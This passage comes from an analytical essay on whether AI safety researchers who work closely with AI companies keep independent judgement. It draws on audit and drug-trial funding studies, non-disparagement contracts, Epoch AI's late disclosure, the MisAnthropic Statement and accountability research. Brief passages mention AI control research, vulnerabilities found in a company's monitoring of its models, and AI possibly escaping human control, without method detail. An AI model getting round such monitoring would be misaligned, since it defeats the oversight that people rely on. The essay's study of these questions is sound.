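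These harms matter to different people. Shlegeris's essay is about moderates' own judgement, so moderates who see clearly but stay silent don't count against his argument. Their silence is a serious problem for journalists, officials and donors who rely on moderates to tell them what goes on inside AI companies. It can also distort other moderates' beliefs, since moderates learn about the companies partly from each other.

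### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on money comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. A randomly chosen half of the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

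Under the old system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks suggested that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants cut their pollution in response by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

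Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the difference can't be due to cleaner plants hiring more honest auditors. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show what central payment would have done without the back-checks. It is also better evidence about what auditors report than about what they believe, since an auditor who writes down a false number just under the limit probably hasn't come to think pollution is less harmful.

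Unlike these auditors, who sold a cheap, routine service that few people outside the regulator read about, METR publishes its conclusions under its own name to an audience that includes hostile experts. The law also sets no limit for rogue deployments, so an evaluator who wanted to please a company would have to do it through wording and emphasis, which are harder to back-check than a number. But an AI company still decides which evaluators to let in, much as the Gujarati plants chose their auditors, and paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't change that.

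The direction of the Gujarat result probably carries over to any evaluator whom a company can choose and drop, but the 80% figure doesn't, since it measures how bad one particular system was. Random assignment would be awkward with so few competent evaluators, but a second team could fairly easily repeat part of the first team's work.

### Who pays for drug trials

In medicine, funding seems to affect findings even when nobody falsifies anything. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. It was written for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical research. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached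 a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

Sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their results, with a risk ratio of 0.83. The review's estimate for harmful side effects was 1.37, but the uncertainty ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been either more or less likely to report favourable results on them.

The sponsored studies were no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). So the difference must come partly from things these checks miss. A manufacturer can test its drug against a weak rival in an otherwise sound trial, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. The reviewers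 were comparing existing studies, so they couldn't rule this out as Duflo and colleagues could.

AI companies' own safety research is the closest parallel, and readers should probably discount its overall conclusions more than its measurements. The parallel with outside moderates is looser, because Redwood's papers on monitoring rarely end with a verdict on a company and so can't easily be too favourable. But a company affects which questions are convenient to study by deciding what data to share. An outside researcher could do excellent work on monitoring for years because the logs were available, and learn very little about how the company decides to release a model.

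Funders other than companies can have the same effect. A commenter under Shlegeris's essay complained that Open Philanthropy often hadn't explained its grant decisions even to applicants, who had to guess what was in fashion. The commenter also repeated a rumour that it avoided funding advocacy to stay on good terms with AI companies. In the commenter's view, people avoid opinions they think a powerful funder dislikes, even if nobody tells them to or punishes them. The rumour is weak evidence, but the general point is plausible, and applicants' guesses would affect which projects they propose even if the funder had no such preference.

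### Donors who own shares

Many moderates answer the charge about money by refusing to take any from AI companies. METR, for instance, has said that it doesn't accept payment from them for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and compute credits. Refusing payment avoids the arrangement that corrupted the Gujarati audits, in which the plant paid its auditor. It doesn't remove every financial tie, because some donors who fund AI safety work have owned stakes in the companies.

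Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reposted part of a New York Times report on the most important of these donors, Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and was one of Anthropic's first investors. He also sat in on Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In early 2025, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesman wouldn't say which nonprofit. If the nonprofit funds AI safety groups, those groups gain whenever Anthropic's share price rises.

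Moskovitz doesn't appear to want silence in return. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, he told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". A grantee would be very unlikely to offend him by making the same criticism. But grantees can't always predict what a donor will tolerate, and a donor may dislike a specific accusation much more than a general call to slow down.

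Anthropic's employees may soon become a second group of such donors. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, nearly all of the company's 5,300 staff are now millionaires. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that many of them are effective altruists or at least sympathetic to the movement, which has long paid for work on AI risk. A small nonprofit that attacks Anthropic this year might therefore offend people it will ask for money next year. But some of them are the employees who told reporters that they were terrified, and they may well be glad to pay for criticism of their employer that they don't feel free to make themselves.

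### Contracts that forbid criticism

OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose the shares they had already earned. For many employees, those shares were worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting AI's effects, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

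Within days of the story, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. US senators later asked OpenAI to give up other ways of penalising critics too, such as barring them from the private sales in which staff turn shares into cash. OpenAI replied only that it had never cancelled earned shares. Shutting critics out of those sales would have looked terrible, so the company may never have meant to do it, but a former employee with a large sum at stake couldn't be sure.

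These terms bound OpenAI employees, and some moderates used to work there, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The terms also made former employees' silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, an outsider might reasonably have thought that more of them would speak up if OpenAI were reckless. That inference no longer held once it came out that the company had required them to stay silent and to hide the requirement.

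Anthropic has faced a similar accusation. A critic whose charges appear in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after the outcry about OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder had described the agreements as ambiguous, but the critic, citing former employees, calls this a lie and says the clauses were explicit. Fortune (2026), reporting on Coxon's resignation, noted that most departing researchers who had gone public until then had criticised OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism. Anthropic may have taken safety more seriously, or it may have been better at keeping people quiet, and the number of public complaints isn't enough to tell which.

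### Epoch AI's late disclosure

Access can come with similar conditions. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its new o3 model with a record score of about 25% on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only afterwards, and several weren't sure they would have contributed had they known.

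Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI was building a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see, to check the company's results.

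The contract distorted what was said in public, but there is no sign that it distorted the mathematics. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and published a score of around 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had reported for an earlier version. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because OpenAI had probably given the earlier version far more computing power and the two tests used different sets of problems. Still, a group that only wanted to protect its funder could have found reasons not to publish the score.

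The episode harmed readers more than it distorted Epoch AI's own beliefs. Its staff knew who had paid and could take that into account when they thought about OpenAI's score, but the readers and mathematicians who didn't know could not. An evaluator can prevent this harm fairly easily by refusing any contract that forbids it to say who is paying, though refusing is harder when the company can find another evaluator who will sign.

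### From safety work to AI companies

Several prominent people have moved from safety nonprofits and funders to AI companies. Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, and Fabien Roger came from Redwood Research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky and Daniela were engaged and that he shared a house with Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. In a case like this, it's very difficult to separate the influence of careers from that of affection.

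In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, meaning the values and habits that the company tries to give them. He had written the report whose 5% risk estimate Yudkowsky ridiculed under Shlegeris's essay, and he later raised that estimate to more than 10%. He thought the role was a good way to reduce the danger, and he discussed at length whether people worried about AI should work for the companies at all. He also wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

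Carlsmith had evidently not come to believe that the danger was small. A critic could answer that the job instead biases how he judges Anthropic compared with other companies, or limits what he will be willing to say about it once he holds its shares. His essay can't settle that, because people can give sincere reasons for a choice that their salary also favours. But it does let readers compare his views in a few years with what he believed when he joined.

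The hope of a job could also affect people who never move to a company. An evaluator who wants to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to avoid annoying it now. But companies also hire people for being good at finding problems, and the METR staff member who discovered new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring surely became more employable. The hope of a job should therefore discourage public attacks on the company's leaders or its right to exist much more than it discourages technical criticism. A useful study would check whether people who later joined a company had criticized it less harshly beforehand. The number of people who moved isn't enough to show this, since a person may join Anthropic because they already thought well of it.

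### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it ...". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to amass power.

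Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. CAIS's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that CAIS joined a coalition, though the statement's website gives CAIS addresses for enquiries. CAIS complained that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. Mint found support for this in Anthropic's filing for the share sale, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. CAIS also objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and alleged that the company had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

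The National counted at least 80 signatories at first, and *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 by the next evening. They included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tegmark, Soares of MIRI, and the heads of ControlAI, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. Guillaume Verdon signed too, although he wants AI built as fast as possible. The names published on the first day included nobody from Redwood Research or METR.

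Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National, but Amodei had already replied in public to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety or the public, such as supporting a California safety law, delaying its Mythos model and giving stock to a public benefit fund. The blogger agreed that these were sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic into several of them.

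Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, claimed in a post on X that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement "yet felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the organisations meant to hold it accountable. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the post.

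Hendrycks was well placed to know what groups had told him, but he named none of them and gave no number. He also wanted the statement to succeed, and had previously advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic. People sometimes tell an organiser that they agree but can't sign because it's kinder than saying the text is crude. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly released AI models, declined more bluntly. According to Dellinger, he believes Anthropic seeks power and doesn't acknowledge the risks it creates, but he found the statement too strong. Some of the silent groups may have felt the same way.

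If Hendrycks's account is accurate, it is an unusually clear case of dependence distorting what groups say in public without changing what they believe. This differs from cultural capture, in which the groups would have come to share Anthropic's outlook. Hendrycks also did not claim that Anthropic had threatened anyone, so his account falls well short of the deliberate effort that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. A company can silence people without threatening them if it is so important to them that they don't want to risk its reaction.

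It is harder to tell why Redwood and METR didn't sign. Their staff may have thought the statement false or unfair. METR also has an ordinary professional reason not to sign, just as an accountant doesn't join a campaign against a firm they audit. And some staff may have worried about losing access. The signatories differ from these groups in what they had to lose as well as in what they believe. PauseAI, for example, has no access to Anthropic's models that the company could revoke. Dellinger suspects some signatories of having their own interests, and points out that Babuschkin's former company, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, which rents a data centre to Anthropic.

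### Private criticism and campaigners' donors

A commenter under Shlegeris's essay thought that being free to speak unfiltered about AI companies was a huge advantage for radicals. Shlegeris accepts that moderates speak less freely, but he wrote in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that he can say most of his "spicy" things privately to the people who need to hear them, without worrying about how random third parties would take them.

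Private bluntness works well when the listener can fix the problem. An engineer who has left a hole in Anthropic's monitoring only needs to be told privately, and publishing the details might help someone exploit it. It works much less well when the problem is the leadership's overall conduct, because the people who could act on that include legislators, investors and researchers deciding where to work. They don't hear what Shlegeris says in meetings and can't check that he said it, so it gives them no reason to trust moderates more. Redwood's public criticism of Google DeepMind gives them more reason to.

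Campaign groups depend on donors too. A group whose supporters give money because they expect a catastrophe would probably lose some donations if it announced that the danger had shrunk, or that Anthropic had done something admirable. PauseAI UK has a small budget, so it can hardly ignore what its supporters want to hear. As with the moderates, this pressure could change what radicals say without changing what they believe, and those who privately think well of a company's safety team may keep that to themselves.

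A campaigner who offends a donor can look for another and carry on with the same work, but an evaluator who loses access to a company's unreleased models can't get it from anyone else. Several independent funders would therefore help a campaign group more than they would help an evaluator such as METR. An evaluator would also need some assurance that a company can't end its access over an unwelcome report.

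## The argument that well-informed listeners keep moderates honest

Friendship and dependence may both distort what moderates believe or say about AI companies. Working with a company could still improve a moderate's judgement overall if its staff correct more errors than they cause, and Shlegeris thinks they do. He lists observations about his own work and the radicals he knows but offers no data, so readers have to piece the argument together themselves.

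### The argument and its premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. A moderate's listeners, mostly staff at AI companies, know a lot about AI and about what goes on inside the companies.
2. These listeners notice bluffing and weak arguments, and think less of anyone who tries them.
3. A moderate who wants to persuade them therefore learns more and claims less.
4. A radical's listeners, mostly officials, prominent people and the general public, know little about AI and engage with it only briefly, so they apply no such pressure.

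Shlegeris concludes that working as a moderate is much better for a person's epistemics, and calls the effect "pretty big". He says many of the radicals he knows seem disconnected from reality and sloppy in their thinking. He describes them as "big fish in a small pond" who learn little about AI from their daily work.

The argument compares two kinds of work, but the people who choose them may already differ. Someone with Shlegeris's taste for arguing with sceptics would probably check their claims carefully in any job. If radicals really are sloppier, their listeners may explain only part of the difference. Following people who switched from one kind of work to the other would be more informative. MIRI moved from research to communications in 2024, so its staff would be an obvious group to study, though the whole field changed a lot over the same period.

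The claim that a radical's listeners apply no pressure is also too strong, because hostile experts read what campaigners publish. In the comments under Shlegeris's essay, Yudkowsky misdescribed an estimate in Carlsmith's report and got the date of another forecast wrong. Other readers corrected him, and he accepted the corrections. Many people on that forum knew both documents, whereas a television audience would almost certainly have let the errors pass. So Shlegeris's claim fits speeches and leaflets much better than a treaty draft for specialists.

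### What a moderate is supposed to gain

Most of the benefits Shlegeris lists concern knowledge, justification, not having to perform, and visible results. He has to know what is going on at the companies because the people he talks to would catch him if he made it up. They also teach him things, and he expects to change his mind when he discusses his work with them. Small changes depend on details, so he pays attention to how office politics affects safety measures at different companies, which he thinks radicals have little reason to care about.

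Company staff can also attack a particular step of an argument, which shows a moderate where it needs work. If they aren't persuaded, the moderate can look for better evidence. A legislator who isn't persuaded may just move on to the next meeting. One commenter added that listeners also need enough time to hear an argument developed and spot its flaws. Listeners with expertise often have that time too, but a patient civil servant might find more errors in an afternoon than a busy engineer does in five minutes.

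A moderate doesn't have to grab attention or sound surer than he is. His listeners are mostly willing to hear from him already, and he can add caveats without worrying that they will make him less persuasive. He also doesn't need to ally with activists who want the same thing for other reasons.

Finally, he makes specific requests and can see whether people act on them. He thinks radicals rarely get to see this, so people who only pretend to agree with them can fool them more easily. He admits moderates have had substantial trouble with this too.

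However, the results are less informative than they look. When a reader asked for examples of success, the main answer was that AI companies were researching AI control and planned to adopt it to some extent, as in Google DeepMind's safety plan. Another reader thought control was so obvious that the companies would probably have worked on it anyway. Someone involved in the effort replied that developing the ideas and arguing for them had made a big difference to the companies' plans. A third view was that companies cut so many corners that they may skip even obvious measures unless outsiders push for them. Moderates can easily overestimate their influence because they can't see what a company would have done without them.

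Shlegeris was cautious about the argument as a whole, saying that he hadn't settled on an overall opinion and that there were various counterpoints. He had written the essay hastily, and when the forum was about to email it to some 30,000 people, he accepted an offer of a day's delay to improve it. He also wrote that the advantages he described aren't in themselves strong reasons to think moderates have the right strategy. People can choose the right cause carelessly or spend years working carefully on one that doesn't matter.

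### Which audiences make people think harder

Psychologists have studied how people think when they expect to justify their views to somebody, a condition they call accountability. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed that their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and the rest did so afterwards.

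The researchers then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric got a 1. Someone who found some crimes disgusting enough to deserve it but also worried about executing an innocent person got a 3. To get a 5, a participant had to explain how such considerations fit together. The average scores were low in every group:

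| Expected audience | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in clearly more complex ways only when they didn't know their audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position. They seem to have anticipated objections from several directions. People who had already taken a position thought in simpler ways when they expected to defend it, apparently because they put their effort into justifying it. Taking a position in private, without having to face an audience, had no such effect.

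When people did know the audience's views, they moved towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, participants averaged 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 with a liberal one and 4.37 with a conservative one. This happened only among people who wrote down their thoughts first, so Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to understand their partner's perspective and had adopted some of it, rather than lazily and automatically avoiding an argument, as the researchers had suspected. For moderates, this is more worrying than simple flattery, because thinking hard about what company staff believe is a large part of their job.

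The experiment is only indirect evidence about moderates. Complex thoughts aren't necessarily accurate, and none of the four questions had a correct answer to check them against. The expected listener was just another participant, so the study also doesn't show whether expert listeners help, the claim Shlegeris's argument depends on most.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people are more likely to consider several points of view if they think their audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock added that people also need to respect the audience, not know its views, and be free of pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and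 warned that there is a big gap between the laboratory and the world.

Other studies support that warning. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability didn't always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead push them towards information acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant improvement in people's moral judgements when researchers held them accountable for either their reasoning or its results. Shlegeris therefore can't rely on a general rule that people think better when others will judge them, and has to show that being judged by company staff has this effect.

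### What kind of audience company staff are

Company staff are well informed, and moderates generally respect them. That respect matters because, according to Lerner and Tetlock, people who think an audience has no legitimate business influencing them may assert their views more vigorously or stop engaging. A radical who regards Anthropic's staff as accomplices would probably learn little from their objections. The friendliness that critics complain about may therefore help moderates learn from the staff's criticism, and a moderate who gave it up completely might lose some of that benefit.

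Whether moderates know the staff's views in advance depends on the subject. A Redwood researcher who proposes a way of monitoring agents can't predict what flaws, if any, an engineer will find. The engineer also wants the right answer, since a monitor that doesn't work is no use to the company. People in the experiment thought hardest under similar conditions.

On larger questions, such as whether the company should train its next model, the researcher can usually guess what most of the staff will say. People in the experiment shifted their views under similar conditions. The same engineers could therefore make a moderate more careful about false alarms but also more likely to go along with the staff on whether to build the model.

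But company staff don't all agree, as the private chats among Coxon's colleagues showed. A moderate who has heard some of them say that AI may kill everyone can't adopt "the company's view", because there isn't one. Some people also don't conform to an audience whose views they know. In the 1989 experiment, among participants who expected a liberal partner, those who took more conservative positions wrote more complex thoughts than those who took liberal positions. People who disagree with an audience and expect to say so may have to think harder than people who go along with it. But this pattern didn't appear with the conservative audience, so it's only weak evidence that a stubborn moderate benefits more from talking with company staff than an agreeable one does.

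The benefits that Shlegeris describes may be largest early on. A moderate who shows engineers a rough draft hasn't committed to much and can easily change it. After publishing ten papers on AI control and persuading donors to fund an organisation that works on it, the same person has a strong reason to defend that approach. Familiarity could also reduce the benefits, because a moderate who has met the same people every month for five years can predict most of what they will say. New listeners could partly restore the benefits, so even a frequent visitor to one company should sometimes meet people at another, or academics who have no stake in any AI company.

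*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a similar dilemma for intelligence analysts. Analysts who depend completely on politicians' approval may become sycophants who are afraid to report bad news. Analysts who answer only to each other may start writing only for each other, which gives politicians little help with urgent decisions. Likewise, a moderate who cared only about AI companies' approval would risk becoming a sycophant, and one who avoided the companies would risk writing only for peers and being little help to the companies. Answering to several audiences is therefore probably safer than answering only to the companies or only to peers.

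### Looking for keys under the streetlight

A commenter on Shlegeris's essay objected that almost all of the benefits he describes apply even more strongly to physicists, who have expert listeners, make arguments they can justify, and find out whether they were right. Yet nobody would conclude that someone worried about AI should become a physicist. The commenter compared the essay to advice to look for your keys near a streetlight because the light is better there. If moderates reason well only because they picked easier questions, their reasoning doesn't help with the harder ones.

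A defender of Shlegeris replied that moderates and radicals aren't asking very different questions. The critic thought this was totally wrong. In the critic's view, moderates ask which cheap measures a company could adopt and how to get it to spend slightly more on safety, while radicals ask the much harder question of how to change AI governance radically enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The defender then retracted the point, calling it "about half wrong", but said that both groups still face many of the same important questions, such as why AI is dangerous, how fast algorithms will improve and how the future is likely to go. He read the essay as a claim about how well people think about these shared questions. He also suggested that the biggest question for radicals in practice is how to win massive support from governments and the public, and that company staff know no more about this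 than anyone else.

This reply supports part of the argument. Someone who spends all day on monitoring learns how often models deceive people and how quickly they are improving, and both facts bear on the shared questions about how dangerous AI is. But well-informed listeners are less able to correct a moderate's claims about those questions. An engineer can refute a claim about false alarms by running a test, but nobody can do that for a claim about what superintelligence would do. A moderate might leave the meeting with well-founded confidence about the first claim and feel equally confident about the second without good reason.

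Visible results can also tempt people towards easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers of intelligence analysts could inflate their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions. They also describe managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers delivered steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company as a whole. A moderate who judges their own work by how many proposals companies adopt could similarly end up proposing things that companies were about to adopt anyway.

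Another commenter thought that working on practical changes doesn't have to mean working on small ones. Someone who wants a large change could ask which parts of it people at the frontier could put in place today, and would get better feedback and a more usable plan. For example, a supporter of a pause could ask chip engineers how an inspector would verify it. The radical proposal would then have informed listeners, and the supporter would learn a lot about whether a pause could work, but much less about how to get governments to agree to one.

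### When demands for detail block an argument

Informed listeners can also be too strict. In an example from the same discussion, one person argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The listener, who is used to narrow technical claims, finds a detail that is unjustified or slightly wrong. The speaker thinks the detail doesn't affect the conclusion, but getting every such detail right might take a decade. The listener decides the speaker doesn't know what they're talking about and goes back to narrower questions, so nobody deals with the larger question.

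The former OpenAI employee agreed that this can be a problem. Another commenter doubted that the details are usually so harmless, and considered ignoring them a core failing of people who like abstract theory. This commenter thought details matter most to people trying to solve the problem and not just draw attention to it. The person who had raised the objection answered that there may not be time to work everything out, so governments will have to act on incomplete arguments. He also thought that these arguments help researchers choose experiments, and that people who had listened to them ran more relevant ones on average.

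How much a listener's objection should count depends on the structure of the argument. If someone argues that an AI could escape human control in any of six ways, and an engineer shows that one of them wouldn't work, the argument is only slightly weaker. But if the argument requires six steps to all happen, showing that one is impossible refutes it. Listeners should therefore say how their objection would affect the argument if it were correct, and speakers should say in advance which details they are relying on.

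This weakens the premise that informed listeners penalise weak arguments. They may instead penalise arguments that are hard to check. Weak arguments are often hard to check, but even a strong argument about something that has never happened will have gaps. A moderate who learns to avoid arguments with gaps would make fewer mistakes in meetings, but might also stop raising the possibilities that first worried them.

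### Private arguments and outside critics

Shlegeris counts private conversation as an advantage, but it also protects arguments from some of their critics. One commenter pointed out that if outsiders who disagreed with Shlegeris could hear his more provocative claims, they might criticise them and win company staff back. He would then have to be even more careful, which ought to be a benefit by his own reasoning about why tough listeners are good for people.

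Someone replied that outside critics are often hostile or misunderstand what they hear, and that people who fear them end up producing empty corporate language. This is a good reason not to publish every meeting, but it is less clear why it should exclude every knowledgeable outsider from attending. A company's engineers will correct a moderate's factual errors about their models, but they won't question an assumption they all share with the moderate. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of reviewers who miss errors in draft reports because they are too alike in outlook. A moderate could fix much of this without giving up candour by removing any confidential details from the argument and showing it to an informed radical.

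### One person's errors and a group's

Another commenter said that radicals are freer to speak openly about AI companies, and the reply was that this freedom matters more for a group's epistemics than for an individual's. The same distinction applies to the whole argument, because moderates could be less accurate than radicals as a group even if each moderate is more accurate than each radical.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the danger of a company's plans from 0 to 10, and the correct rating is 5. Moderates' ratings average 4.5, because they all think slightly too well of the company, and have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) of 0.5. Radicals' ratings average 5.2 but vary much more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A group's bias is its average rating minus the correct one, so it is −0.5 for moderates and +0.2 for radicals.

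We can measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. It equals the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared. For one moderate, this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. For one radical, it is 0.04 + 1.44 = 1.48, so anyone who could ask only one person would do better to ask a moderate.

Suppose we average the ratings of ten people whose individual errors are independent. Some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out, and the variance falls to a tenth. But averaging doesn't reduce the moderates' shared bias, because they all lean in the same direction.

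| Whose rating | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moderate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One radical | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| Average of ten moderates | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Average of ten radicals | 0.04 | 0.144 | 0.184 |
| Average of the two groups' averages | 0.0225 | 0.042 | about 0.065 |

The radicals' error is smaller than the moderates' once each group has at least six people. Adding more moderates can never bring their error below 0.25, whereas the radicals' error can fall almost to 0.04. Averaging the two groups gives the smallest error, because one tends to err low and the other high.

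This reversal depends heavily on the assumptions. If radicals overestimated the danger by 0.5 instead of 0.2, a group of ten would have an error of 0.394, and moderates would be more accurate at every group size. The assumption that people's errors are independent matters even more. Radicals who read the same books and repeat the same slogans tend to make the same mistakes. If the individual errors of any two people in the same group had a correlation of 0.5, ten moderates would have an error of about 0.39 and ten radicals about 0.83. A correlation of only about 0.09 within both groups would erase the radicals' lead. The advantage of combining the groups depends less on independence within each group. Even with the correlation of 0.5, combining them gives an error of about 0.25, as long as moderates' individual errors are unrelated to radicals'.

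Nobody has measured these quantities for real moderates and radicals, but the example shows how Shlegeris could be right about individuals while everyone who relies on them still has a problem. Company staff who correct a moderate's mistakes reduce that person's variance. If the same staff advise every moderate, they may also give them all the same bias, which talking to more moderates won't reveal. An official who can hire only one adviser might reasonably choose a moderate for their care with details. A donor who has already consulted five moderates would probably learn more from a well-informed radical than from a sixth moderate who talks to the same engineers.

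## What campaigning to the public does to radicals' judgement

Shlegeris thinks that campaigning harms radicals' judgement in other ways besides keeping them away from experts. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he suggests that the pressure to win attention, keep allies and sound confident leads campaigners to repeat their side's slogans and test their own views less. He finds it bizarre that readers of LessWrong, the forum where he posted the essay, know the dangers of activism well but seem to have paid them little attention since becoming activists themselves. He still calls radical activism very promising, and hopes campaigners will look at historical analogies and find ways to limit the damage.

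### Attention, allies and certainty

A volunteer might hand out two leaflets, one about experts' disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control, and the other with the claim that AI will kill everyone within five years. If passers-by take more copies of the second, the volunteer will probably print more of it, and will then spend the next few months defending its claim, even though its popularity is no reason to think it's more accurate.

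A critic of PauseAI made a similar point in *What is the risk level above which you’d be OK with pausing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic argued that a more emotional and political debate favours whoever is better at activism, and contrasted "symmetric" weapons, which work equally well whether or not their users are right, with "asymmetric" ones, which favour people who are right. If campaigning is a symmetric weapon, campaigners can learn from a growing crowd only that their message is appealing. The critic admitted that the objection was partly an aesthetic preference.

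Working with allies can make it awkward to correct their mistakes. Miller, the main organiser of PauseAI UK, announced what he believed was the first joint protest by different AI activist groups. The main partner was Pull the Plug, which focuses on harms that AI is already causing. Miller found its organisers sincere and good to work with. But he observed that most people in AI safety like such coalitions in theory and have misgivings when the partner doesn't emphasise existential risk. A campaigner who thinks an ally's leaflet exaggerates has a reason to say nothing until after the march. Like a moderate's dependence on a company, this would distort what the campaigner says before it distorts what they believe.

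Sounding certain may affect fellow campaigners more than it affects the public. When Yudkowsky ridiculed the moderates' old forecasts in the comments on Shlegeris's essay, another commenter defended him by saying that the forecasts' flaws were obvious to anyone who really thought about them. A third commenter doubted that such claims do any good, since opponents don't share the premises and people who already agree don't need persuading. This commenter thought the claims mostly influence onlookers who found the question confusing at the time and now decide that the answer was obvious all along. Those onlookers have learned the answer but not how they could have predicted it. The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky's confidence makes some already gloomy people gloomier through social proof.

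The defender replied that people can still learn from an error they notice only in hindsight. When someone finds a counterexample to a theorem, mathematicians go back to the proof and ask why nobody spotted the flaw. Yudkowsky had also written in 2021 that his behaviour seemed to imply a median date for human-level AI well before 2050, so he deserves some credit for the prediction. But his scorn adds no evidence, and could easily discourage a newcomer from asking how he knew.

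### Ngo's comparison with environmentalism

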